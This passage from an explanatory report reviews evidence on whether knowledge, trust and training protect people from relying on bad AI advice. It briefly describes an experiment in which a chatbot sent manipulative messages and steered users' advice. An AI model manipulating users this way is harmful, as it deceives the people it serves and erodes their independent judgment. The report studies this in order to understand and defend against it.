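Knowledge of the subject helps a little. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who were good at spotting misinformation flagged more of the chatbot's manipulative messages but followed its steered advice about as often as everyone else. People who trusted AI more followed more of the steered advice.

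The evidence on training is thin, and most of it comes from research on misinformation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,075 people, in which teaching people about manipulative tactics made them better at telling reliable information from unreliable without making them distrust everything, which is the right kind of improvement. But they also cite five experiments in which people who learned to recognize emotional manipulation got no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Their own briefing about chatbots' tactics had no significant effect on what people did minutes later.

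Training specifically about AI has reduced inappropriate reliance in some studies, but Lu and colleagues note that it worked only for people with certain characteristics. The physicians in Pakistan who took a 20-hour course were still much less accurate when the AI's recommendations contained errors. It is unclear how long any benefit lasts. People start to ignore repeated warnings, and what they learn about one model's typical mistakes may not apply to its replacement.
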